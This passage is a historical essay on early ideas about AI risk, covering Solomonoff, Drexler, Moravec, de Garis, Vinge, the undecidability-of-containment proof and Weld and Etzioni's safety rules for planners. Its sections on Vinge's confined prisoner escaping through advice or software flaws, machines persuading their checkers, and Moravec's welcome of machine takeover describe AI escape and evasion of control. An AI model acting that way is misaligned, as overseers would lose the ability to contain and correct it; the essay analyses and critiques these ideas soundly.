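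Spending has surprisingly little effect on the wait in the model. Cutting it a hundredfold, from *R* = 1 to *R* = 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long. If Solomonoff was right, cutting research budgets could give people some extra years to prepare, but only cutting them to nothing could prevent the explosion.

### What the model assumes

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. It had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but he said that beyond those, people had only a faith based on past performance. Still, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, which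 would be enough for Milestone G.

The hundredfold figure comes from the least trustworthy part of the curve. With *R* = 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years, 3.8 times after eight and about 11.6 times after ten. It passes 100 times about six weeks before the curve reaches infinity, when the price of computing would have to halve every two weeks. A community a hundred times larger might think of improvements that fast, but somebody would still have to build factories and make the chips. If the feedback had no effect and prices kept halving every four years, the same spending would make the community only about 4.3 times its original size after eleven years.

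In his model, Solomonoff also treated ten thousand machines as equal to ten thousand good scientists and assumed that a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. This could overstate progress, since researchers may get in one another's way or run out of easy discoveries. In a postscript, Solomonoff argued that the model instead understated progress, because human scientists communicate through speech, which carries little information, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. He thought this could offset another likely mistake, since the hardware equal to one brain might cost three to ten times more than he had supposed. At the rate of progress he assumed, the higher cost alone would delay the starting point by about six to thirteen years.

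Solomonoff's model is still useful for showing what a forecast of an intelligence explosion must include. Good had argued that machines could design better machines. Predicting when this would lead to an explosion also requires knowing how much each improvement speeds up the next, and Solomonoff assumed this without measurements.

### Too much change at once

Solomonoff worried that society could not absorb so much new technology. He listed what the previous hundred years had brought, including relativity, cars, airplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers. He wrote that a person might need years to understand any one of them, and that a scientific community a hundred times larger could present people with all of them in a single year. People had handled even slower changes poorly. They had decades to think about nuclear energy but, in his opinion,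 gained neither military security nor cheap electricity from it.

Solomonoff hoped that the machines would help with this as well. They could explain each new technology in terms people understood, and if they could not, people "would be foolish indeed to use it in any way." They could also predict the results of social policies. He saw several limits to this, one of which was that publishing a prediction can make it come true or keep it from coming true. If predicting that many people will be hurt would cause that result, and predicting that nobody will be hurt would prevent it, either forecast would be accurate. The machine would then need "ethical guidelines" for choosing between them, or a person would have to decide which to publish.

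In that case, the machine would choose what happens to people, so its aims would matter a great deal. Solomonoff did not say how to write the guidelines or how to tell whether the machine followed them. He was more concerned that people would feed it selected data to get the answer they wanted, and he thought this would be less of a problem if the machine had independent access to all available information. Someone who feared the machine's own motives would want to restrict that access, but Solomonoff never discussed a machine that might resist its owners. Even if the machines were completely obedient, on his forecast people would have very little time to decide what to do with each discovery.

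### Drexler's case against a ban

The engineer Eric Drexler also expected an abrupt change, but he offered a strategy for preparing for it. *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, in which molecular machines he called assemblers would build things. Some could copy themselves, and Drexler feared that dangerous replicators could bring utter disaster. He also forecast advanced AI, and thought automated engineering systems might work a million times faster than human engineers. He expected whichever country or alliance developed these technologies first to gain "a temporary but overwhelming military advantage."

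Drexler seriously considered several ways to stop the research. Individual researchers could refuse to take part, but others would carry on. A popular movement could persuade a democracy to ban the research, but such movements can succeed only where the people hold power, so a ban would let a more repressive state take the lead. He thought this would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons. A country without them could still resist an occupier, since nuclear weapons cannot by themselves occupy territory or rule people, but he thought an aggressive state with advanced AI and replicators could conquer or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis."

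A verifiable worldwide ban seemed more promising to him, but he saw two obstacles. The first was defining what to forbid. A nuclear treaty can do this because nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, but modern computing leads to advanced AI in small steps, each with medical, military and economic benefits, and there is no natural place to stop. The second was verification. Inspectors can find reactors and weapons systems because these are fairly large, but they could not be sure that no laboratory, or hacker in a basement, was about to make a software breakthrough. To impose a ban by force, one power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals and then watch the whole world forever, while resisting the temptation to use the technology itself. He wrote that policing on a totalitarian scale might work, but would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease."

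Fredkin had already said that somebody would always continue developing AI, and Drexler explained why more fully in *Engines of Creation*. His argument that a halt would be hard to verify is strongest if one person with an ordinary computer can make the decisive advance. If advanced AI requires large, expensive installations, inspectors can look for them, and AI is more like nuclear technology than he allowed. Drexler could not settle this question because nobody yet knew what such a machine would need.

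Drexler wanted opponents of the technology to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay," which would postpone particular threats until people had prepared for them. Philosophers later called a similar idea differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

### Keeping a lead long enough to be careful

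If the democracies could not stop the technology, they might race to develop it. Drexler thought an all-out secret effort would be dangerous too, because the Soviet leadership would learn of it, fear a decisive weapon and perhaps attack while it still could. He did not trust a balance of power either, though one had kept some peace for four decades. Countries had survived being several years behind in nuclear technology, but with replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal."

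Drexler gave serious thought to developing the technologies jointly with the Soviet bloc. He observed that arms negotiators try to hinder each other and argue over words, while engineers on a joint project share a goal and the language of mathematics. The United States and the Soviet Union had already flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s. He also argued that verifying a ban would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, a relationship as close as full cooperation. Equal strength would not make the two sides safe, in his view, because they would be like two gunmen with weapons drawn, each able to remove the threat from the other by shooting first.

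He therefore wanted the democracies to keep their lead and use it to gain time. The lead had to be large enough for them to "proceed with caution," because people who feared losing the race might panic. Meanwhile, he thought the democracies should avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, keep their institutions as open as they could, and offer the Soviets a part in the work.

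This plan works only if the leaders know how much time they have. Drexler had argued that a ban would fail because no one could tell whether a hidden laboratory was close to a breakthrough, but the democracies would have the same trouble judging their own lead. If a single day could decide the outcome and nobody could see how close the rivals were, careful people in the leading countries would be under constant pressure to hurry. The plan therefore depends on the democracies having a lead so large that they do not need to know its exact size. Drexler thought they had one because they led in software and biotechnology.

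### Sealed laboratories and redundant designs

For the time that the lead provided, Drexler proposed sealed assembler laboratories, in which people could experiment with replicators without letting them out, as well as assemblers with deliberately limited abilities and secrecy about how the first ones worked. These are forms of containment, and Vernor Vinge later argued in *The coming technological singularity* (1993) that confinement could not work on superhuman machines. A sealed laboratory suits replicators because its owner needs nothing dangerous to leave it, but the owner of a thinking machine wants to use its ideas, which requires letting them out.

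Drexler also thought people could build trustworthy systems out of unreliable parts if they used redundancy and a diversity of designs. He applied this to organizations as well as machines, saying that "erratic people of limited competence" could form competent institutions. He pointed out that no one person knew how to get to the Moon, yet a dozen people had walked on it, because institutions had brought many people together to generate and test ideas.

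Drexler used the example of a bridge held up by cables to show how much redundancy can achieve. The printed arithmetic is faulty, an error acknowledged in the book's web edition, but a new calculation with simple numbers confirms the principle. Suppose a bridge needs at least five cables to stand, each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on any given day, and a crew replaces broken cables overnight.

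A bridge with five cables falls as soon as one breaks, which happens on about 1 day in 73. With a sixth cable, it falls only if two break on the same day. Six cables form 15 pairs, and the chance that both cables in a particular pair break is 1/365 × 1/365, so the daily risk is roughly 15/133,225, or a little over 1 in 9,000. With a seventh cable, three have to break on the same day, and the daily risk drops below one in a million.

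This multiplication is valid only if the cables fail independently. Suppose an earthquake breaks all of them together on an average of 1 day in 10,000. The table gives the average time before the bridge falls, without and with earthquakes.

| Number of cables | Independent failures only | With a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24.5 years | 13 years |
| 7 | 3,800 years | 27 years |

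Without the earthquake, the seventh cable would add thousands of years to the bridge's life. It actually adds about 14, and an eighth would add almost nothing, because the bridge would still fall in the first earthquake. An engineer who had measured only how often single cables break would have no warning of this.

Diverse designs are meant to make failures independent again. Seven copies of a program with a mistake in it will all give the wrong answer at once. If separate teams write the programs in different ways and the system compares the results, an error in one is less likely to appear in the others. It can still happen, since programmers with the same training and instructions may misunderstand the same thing.

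Very capable machines would be harder to make independent of one another. Several might share a flaw because their builders copied the same successful method or made the same mistake in describing the same goal. A clever machine could also persuade the machines checking it to help it. Redundancy would still catch many ordinary errors, and Drexler was right that it can make a system far more reliable than any of its parts. But to know how much it helps with superintelligence, builders would need to know how likely the machines are to fail together, which they could not learn from experience with one machine at a time.

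### Shields built by machines

Drexler did not expect containment to last forever. He wanted the democracies to use their lead to build "active shields", automated defenses made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Unlike a weapon, a shield would protect without threatening. His example was a space defense that could fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general would command it day to day, and it would be useless for attack.

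To design these shields, he proposed having engineers, hackers, biologists and automated engineering systems compete in the sealed laboratories, with some inventing threats and others defenses over many rounds. He took the idea partly from Lenat's EURISKO, which had evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. People would later test the most promising shields in Earthlike environments in space.

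Drexler admitted that he could not accurately describe the threats or the shields. He argued that defense was still possible because it had worked in very different settings. Cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria, and societies against criminals and invaders. In each case, the defender is already established, knows the ground and has more resources nearby than the intruder. He expected the leading force to stop rivals from catching up, so the shields would only have to stop what someone could assemble in secret. He also noted that institutions could control other institutions, and thought these examples suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems."

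These examples show that no general law favors the attacker, but they are weaker evidence that a particular defense will hold. Drexler conceded that defenses had often failed too, and life on Earth survived those failures partly because there were always other bodies and other countries. If a shield around the whole planet failed, there would be no others to fall back on. His examples also involve similar opponents, so they support using machines to supervise machines but offer little evidence about whether people could supervise machines far cleverer than they are.

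People would also have to trust the automated engineers before they had the shields, because the shields' strength would come from those engineers' equivalent of a million-year lead. Good had similarly relied on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it. Drexler's version is safer because many systems with different designs would test one another's work, so people would not depend on a single adviser. But somebody would still have to establish that the first automated engineers were doing what their builders wanted, while rivals might be catching up.

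Drexler recognized that people would need better ways to judge such questions, and "Can we trust this AI system?" was among the disputes he expected. He proposed a "fact forum," a public procedure that borrowed from courts and scientific journals. Each side would list what it considered the key facts in order of importance, and a referee would then lead both sides through argument, cross-examination and negotiation toward a balanced statement of what people knew and did not know. He thought people could do little to slow technology but could "speed the growth of foresight," and his greatest fear for the democracies was sloth, not wickedness or stupidity. The forum would have helped with disputes in which evidence existed but was obscured by partisan argument, though in 1986 there was hardly any evidence about machines of this kind.

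### Moravec's machine descendants

Unlike Drexler, who wanted to keep people in charge, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect that machines would take over. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and called the change a "genetic takeover." People already stored much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers. He expected that machines would sooner or later handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help," and that culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology.

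According to a summary of Moravec's book on the Social Science Research Council's website, he expected machines to match people within forty years, both in reasoning and in perceiving and acting on a complex environment. Moravec considered mobility critical, unlike Solomonoff, who started with mathematics and science.

Moravec's forecast, like Solomonoff's, began with hardware. Blair writes in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that Moravec plotted the growth of computing power on a curve, estimated the computing power of the brain and extended the curve until it reached that estimate. To estimate the brain's power, Moravec worked out how much computation was needed to do the job of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled that up to the whole brain. The result was about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer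 to reach that figure by 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030.

Solomonoff thought ten million dollars would already buy the hardware in 1985, 25 years before Moravec's date. But he expected prices to halve only every four years, while Moravec's two dates imply a halving about every eighteen months. By 2030, Solomonoff's assumptions give a price of about 4,000 dollars, not far from Moravec's thousand. The two forecasts reach these similar prices from different assumptions about both the brain and the rate of progress, and their agreement is weak evidence that either was right. Neither price forecast shows when someone will know how to program the machine. Solomonoff gave a separate, very wide range for that in Milestone B. Moravec relied more heavily on the idea that sufficient hardware would bring the ability with it.

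He also argued that, to survive, a culture must eventually build the machines. In his view, a culture that stands still will sooner or later meet a danger it cannot handle, such as a deadly new virus or an asteroid. A larger, more diverse and more capable culture has a better chance of noticing such dangers and dealing with them, and machines can expand into space and improve themselves far beyond the limits of human bodies.

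Good had similarly claimed in 1965 that survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he meant the survival of people, whereas Moravec meant the survival of a culture and was content for machines to carry it on after humans had gone. Moravec thought a future without people could still be a success, and that losing control of the machines was no more a disaster than parents being outlived by their children. Readers who care about the people themselves have no reason to accept this outcome, and even those who care mainly about culture would want some assurance that the machines would preserve what is valuable in it.

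The argument also gives less reason to hurry than it may seem to. Asteroid impacts large enough to end civilization are very rare, so a delay of a few decades to make the machines safer would add little to that risk. A deadly virus could come sooner, which is a stronger reason to hurry. Moravec did not compare the yearly risk from other dangers with how much another year of preparation would reduce the risk from the machines, and the amount of hurry that is justified depends on that comparison.

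He continued to reject going back, saying in a 1995 remark recorded by Elon University that reversing the evolution of technology would be a bigger disaster because "most of us would starve." That is a good argument against abolishing existing technology, but a person can ask for a delay in building superintelligence without wanting to abolish what already exists. Weizenbaum, still a critic of his own field, called the book dangerous. Brad Leithauser's magazine review was titled *No Loyalty to DNA*.

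### De Garis and the question of who should rule

Hugo de Garis raised the same prospect with AI researchers in *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in the Summer 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* (de Garis, 1989). He expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the brain within one human generation, and researchers to learn how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called the resulting machines "artilects," short for artificial intellects. He predicted that the main question in twenty-first-century politics would be whether people or artilects should be the dominant species, and he asked for a world conference to debate it.

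De Garis (1990) set out the reasoning in a companion paper, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989. He compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, saying that very few of those physicists had thought hard about nuclear war when they first heard that the uranium atom could be split. He argued that people controlled the atomic bomb because it was "totally stupid," whereas an artilect might turn against them of its own accord.

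De Garis allowed that people might build intelligent machines that remained perfectly obedient, but he was concerned with machines that could experiment on their own structure and keep the changes that worked. The cleverer such a machine became, the faster it could redesign itself, until it saw people as people see mice. Its builders might give it a moral code, but later modifications could remove any sympathy for human beings that the code had produced. He thought Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that keep robots obedient and harmless, were inappropriate for machines that changed themselves at random. If materials ran short, the machine might decide to get rid of the hungriest of the inferior species. He noted that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms.

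De Garis asked how such a machine could judge whether a change to itself was an improvement. Every machine must have top-level structures that determine what counts as good, with nothing above them to evaluate them. He asked what "quality" could mean if the machine altered those structures. He suspected that artilects might have to use survival as the measure, as living things do. Machines selected for survival would have no particular reason to be kind to anyone.

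De Garis did not consider that a machine could use its present aims to judge a proposed change to itself before making it, and reject any change that would lead it to pursue different aims. A machine that aimed to protect people would then have a reason to keep that aim. Self-modification therefore need not be as random as de Garis supposed. But this helps only if the builders give the machine the right aims before it starts changing itself, and if it correctly predicts how each change will affect its future behavior.

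De Garis also made part of his case true by definition. He wrote that an artilect "by definition, is beyond our control" and that obedient machines were not artilects in his sense. This left open whether anyone would build an uncontrollable machine, which he treated as a political question. He thought a world state able to enforce a ban was unlikely to exist within 20 to 50 years. Armed forces would say they could not risk stopping in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers, so they might keep funding the work "until it is too late." Drexler, facing the same rivalry, had wanted the democracies to stay ahead. De Garis thought the danger was a strong reason to create at least a skeleton world government within a generation, and he hoped that global telecommunications and a common language would make this idea less naive than it sounded.

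De Garis then asked whether a moratorium, if people could get one, should last forever. He imagined two political factions, the "Cosmists" and the "Terras". The Cosmists would think it a crime on a cosmic scale to prevent the next stage of evolution, which is close to Moravec's position. The Terras would resist that stage whatever the consequences, because human survival was at stake. Proof that the machines were controllable would not end the disagreement, since the Cosmists wanted the artilects to be free to develop as they wished. De Garis expected it to become a worldwide military conflict.

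De Garis suggested that one way to avoid the conflict was to send the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences. But some Terran politicians might think even this too risky, because the artilects could come back. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that this resembled Moravec's suggestion that machines living in space might leave the Earth alone for a while. De Garis later led a Brain Builder Group in Kyoto, and he was still predicting the same conflict two decades later in *The Artilect War*.

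## Vernor Vinge's case that containment would fail, 1993

Vernor Vinge thought that no laboratory would hold a superhuman mind, whereas Drexler had hoped to keep dangerous machines in sealed laboratories while people learned which ones to trust. Vinge made his case in *The coming technological singularity*, a paper for a two-day symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center cosponsored in Ohio in March 1993. The organizers wanted people to think about the science and technology that space exploration would require over the next thousand years, according to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), but Vinge told them that the human era might end in about thirty years.

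Good's 1970 call for safeguards had gone almost unread, but Vinge's paper spread widely, partly because it was easy to obtain and share. A notice at the top let anyone copy or translate the entire article in any medium. Readers could download it from NASA's technical reports server, and *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge also had readers from his fiction and a memorable name for his subject, "the Singularity." He used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress and people's existing models of the future stop working, not to suggest that anything would become infinite.

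The economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea discussed carefully. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he wrote that it had been the topic of "thousands of conversations," few of which stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec were among those who did not. After Vinge died in 2024, the novelist John Scalzi wrote that the idea had become so common "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor" (quoted in Popular Science, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*).

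### The argument and its dates

Vinge's reasoning has four steps:

1. People will probably create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new minds would then create still more intelligent ones, on a shorter time scale.
2. Governments cannot stop this, even if all of them are in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first."
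3. Physical confinement is "intrinsically impractical," because the machine would find a way out.
4. Builders could put rules into the machine's mind, such as Asimov's laws, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than machines without them. Competition would therefore favor the more dangerous models.

Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage on the last invention, including the proviso that the machine be docile, and said that Good had not pursued the idea's "most disturbing consequences." In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction a possible result, but suggested that it might not be the scariest one, since minds of human ability could also be used as parts of larger systems in a posthuman world, much as people use animals.

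He based the dates largely on the steady growth of computing power. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, each factor of ten takes about five years, so hardware would match the brain in about 2007 by the first estimate and 2042 by the second.

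Vinge expected the software to take many false starts and to be finished only after hardware had substantially passed the brain. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) kept the 2005–2030 range but called software complexity the strongest argument against a singularity. He proposed a half-joking law that the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, a millionfold improvement in hardware brings just six times the gain of a tenfold improvement, so exponential growth in hardware produces steady growth in what computers can do, not a runaway.

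Hanson objected to how quickly Vinge expected change to follow the first superhuman machine. In a follow-up message, *Singularity*, he wrote that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years, and had offered no analysis to support this. Vinge relied mainly on an analogy. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and he thought faster minds would open a similar gap. The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible, but it does not show when the acceleration would happen or how fast it would be.

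### A mind a million times faster

To argue that confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that a prisoner could, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The table converts outside time into the prisoner's time.

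| Outside time | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | About 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | About 57,500 years |

Vinge called a fast mind of human quality "weakly superhuman," and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. A "strongly superhuman" mind would also think better. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that it would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He considered strong superhumanity the better guide to the future. The house example is therefore meant to show that even the weaker kind could escape.

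But the dog example also shows why speed alone may not be enough. The prisoner has plenty of time to think but receives little new information. If a keeper answers one message a minute through an eight-hour day, the prisoner gets 480 replies and waits nearly two years for each, and it needs those replies to learn what the keeper is like. How much this limits the prisoner depends largely on what escape requires. Finding a flaw in the software that confines it mostly takes patient search, and someone who could study a program for 2,700 years would probably find several. Persuading a keeper to release it takes knowledge of that keeper, which long reflection can only partly replace.

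The keepers can also control when the machine runs. They could run it for 3.6 milliseconds, which gives it an hour to think, and then pause it for a week while they read the answer. The machine would get one hour of thought a week instead of 19,000 years, and the keepers would lose little, because their own reading speed already limited how fast they could use its answers.

In the original paper the prisoner escapes by giving advice, whereas the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), mentions only "a way to escape." This detail matters because people can restrict a machine's advice. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a machine allowed one yes-or-no answer a day would need more than five years to transmit a page of 2,000 letters. It would have great difficulty persuading people to release it, but it could still do harm if they asked whether to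 build a particular device and trusted the answer. A safer restriction is to accept only answers that people can check without trusting the machine, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line.

Restrictions like these make confinement a matter of degree, so Vinge's phrase "intrinsically impractical" is too strong. But they work by limiting what the machine can do, and an owner who wants business strategies or weapon designs will want more than yes-or-no answers. Vinge's case against confinement therefore relies heavily on his claim about competition.

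### What computability theory proves about containment

More than two decades later, a group of computer scientists offered what looked like a mathematical proof of Vinge's conclusion. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They argued that no such strategy can exist. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The argument runs as follows:

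1. Suppose there is a perfect checker that can take any program and input and always say correctly whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then carries out some harmful act.
3. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T finishes. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
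4. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

The proof is sound, but it has very little to do with intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and can do at least one harmful thing. An ordinary laptop with an internet connection also meets that description. They acknowledged that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway.

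Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a method that can check every program, while engineers want to check particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Builders could also design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. CSER added that a program predictable in principle may still be very hard to predict in practice.

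An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used themselves, the "busy beaver", supports this reply. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify it. In 2016, about 40 tiny five-state programs were still unresolved. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by working on individual programs, and produced a computer-checked proof.

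The definition of "containable" is also demanding, because the control strategy must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. Someone worried about catastrophe would give up the second requirement. A gatekeeper that runs only programs with a proof of safety does not have to solve the halting problem. It will block many harmless programs, though the theorem does not show how many. A time limit also helps, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) drew a similar lesson from the same mathematics in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They recommended building safety into a machine's architecture, with a guarantee that it always halts, instead of trying to test an arbitrary machine afterward.

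In the journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) claimed only that "total" containment was impossible. They now said that approximate checks could, at best, reduce the error rate to something "arbitrarily small, yet positive." They still doubted that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, could handle a machine that takes in the state of the whole world. That is a serious practical worry, and would be even if the halting problem were easy, because nobody has a precise definition of harm or a good enough model of how people would react to what the machine does.

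### Whether rivals make restraint impossible

Vinge's second and third steps are in tension. Rivals race for an advantage, but the winner gains none if the machine is certain to escape, so a government that believed his whole argument would have little reason to want to be first.

A small example shows when the race happens anyway. Suppose a country with a machine under control gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If a machine escapes, each country loses 100. Both countries put the chance of escape at 10 percent.

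| Situation | Expected value to one country |
|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 |
| Only the rival builds | 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19 |
| Both race, with equal chances of winning | −10 |

In this example, if the rival holds back, building makes a country slightly worse off, so both can hold back and neither has a reason to cheat. If the rival is racing, joining in is better than staying out. Restraint therefore depends on each side being able to see that the other is holding back, and Drexler had explained why that might be difficult. It also fails if one side is so confident that it puts the chance of escape below about 9 percent, because that country will build regardless of what its rival does.

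So deadly fear can make restraint stable, though Vinge thought it would make no difference. His better argument, elsewhere in the paper, was that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters." If every step up to the last is profitable and nobody can tell which step is the last, countries may race into a disaster they would all have chosen to avoid.

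Vinge returned to the danger in his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators. He imagined two states with military programs, each convinced that final victory would go to whoever achieved superintelligence first. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the last hours of the race both would take very big chances. He thought this "might be a real extinction event."

### A technical answer from mainstream AI

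Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave something like an answer to Vinge's fourth step, that safe rules make a weaker machine, though probably not intentionally. They presented the paper, which they called "a call to arms," at the main American AI conference. They were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on "softbots," programs that carry out tasks on a computer for their users. They cited Asimov but neither Vinge nor Good. They worried about a softbot that deletes irreplaceable files when told to free up disk space, not about superintelligence.

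In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless somebody finds a credible way to make them safe. Vinge had predicted that competition would reward the machines without rules. Each may be right about a different kind of harm. A software agent that deletes files hurts the person who chose it, and that person will pay for a safer one. Buyers have less reason to pay for safety when a machine gives its owner an advantage this year and endangers everyone in ten years.

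Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. They gave the planners two kinds of rules.

The stricter one, *dont-disturb(C)*, forbids any action that makes the condition C false. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's *j*th action. Any instance of C that holds in W₀ must also hold in every Wⱼ. The agent does not have to repair violations that already exist. If the rule protects the privacy of someone's files and one file is public at the start, the agent may leave it public. A set of these rules can never contradict itself, because doing nothing satisfies all of them. If rules instead require conditions to be true, checking whether they are consistent is undecidable.

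The milder rule, *restore(C)*, lets the agent disturb C while working as long as C holds again at the end. An agent that unpacks compressed files to search them must compress them again afterward. The user's goal overrides *restore*, but *dont-disturb* overrides the user's goal. An agent that can free up disk space only by destroying valuable files must therefore refuse the order.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner works out whether any of the action's effects could break a *dont-disturb* rule. If one could, it has four options:

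- **Disavow** the threat, if the effect was already true at the start.
- **Confront** it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that condition is false.
- **Evade** it, by arranging things so that the rule still holds after the action.
- **Refuse** the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the rule requires every file to either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting *paper.tex*, which has no copy. The planner cannot disavow the threat, because the file exists, and cannot confront it, because deletion removes a file under any conditions. It can evade the threat by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse to delete the file. The rule delays the user by a few seconds of copying and makes the softbot more useful, which is a counterexample to Vinge's claim in its general form. Each check is also quick, because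 its time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. But searching for a safe plan can take much longer than searching for any plan, and may never end.

The method would help much less with Vinge's prisoner. It assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing but the agent changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. In such a model, the only effect of printing a page of advice is a printed page. The model leaves out what people do after reading it, so the planner would find nothing to forbid. Someone also has to write down everything worth protecting. A planner that must not delete a file could replace its contents with blanks, because the file would still exist. A person would notice the missing condition and add it, but a cleverer planner would find more such gaps than people could think of in advance.

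Weld and Etzioni said their work raised more questions than it answered, the most important being how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also considered agents that would stop people from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find them extremely annoying. Pynadath and Tambe responded to their call in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, presented at a workshop seven years later, in 2001.

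### Making people smarter instead

Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or confine superhuman machines, so he looked for a way to influence how they arrived. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, though it may be unclear which push is the right one. The option he discussed most was intelligence amplification, which uses computers to extend human minds. He thought this was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better software for group work, and direct links between brains and machines. He noted that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus.

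Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than AI, and he admitted that he had not. Amplifying a few individuals could create a "rather sinister elite." Millions of years of deadly competition have also shaped human nature, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. His remark that advances in amplification often help AI, and vice versa, points to another problem. Smarter researchers would build machines sooner as well as understand them better, so amplification improves safety only if it speeds up understanding more than building. Vinge did not call for cutting AI research to improve those odds.

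In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the value of planning might depend on the speed of the takeoff. A "hard takeoff," in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, would be very hard to plan for. A "soft takeoff" over decades, or perhaps more than a century, would leave time for thoughtful experiments. He had told Hanson's commentators in 1998 that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, but expected a very fast one.

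## Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind, 1996 to 2008

Vinge hoped that superhuman machines would arrive slowly, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager, wanted them as soon as possible. Yudkowsky read about the Singularity in 1996, in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, an email from 1998, he recalled thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." At first he saw no need to control such machines, but he later became one of the best-known advocates of solving control before anyone builds superintelligence.

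Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in *Sites*, a message to an email list for technological optimists. He offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life," which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

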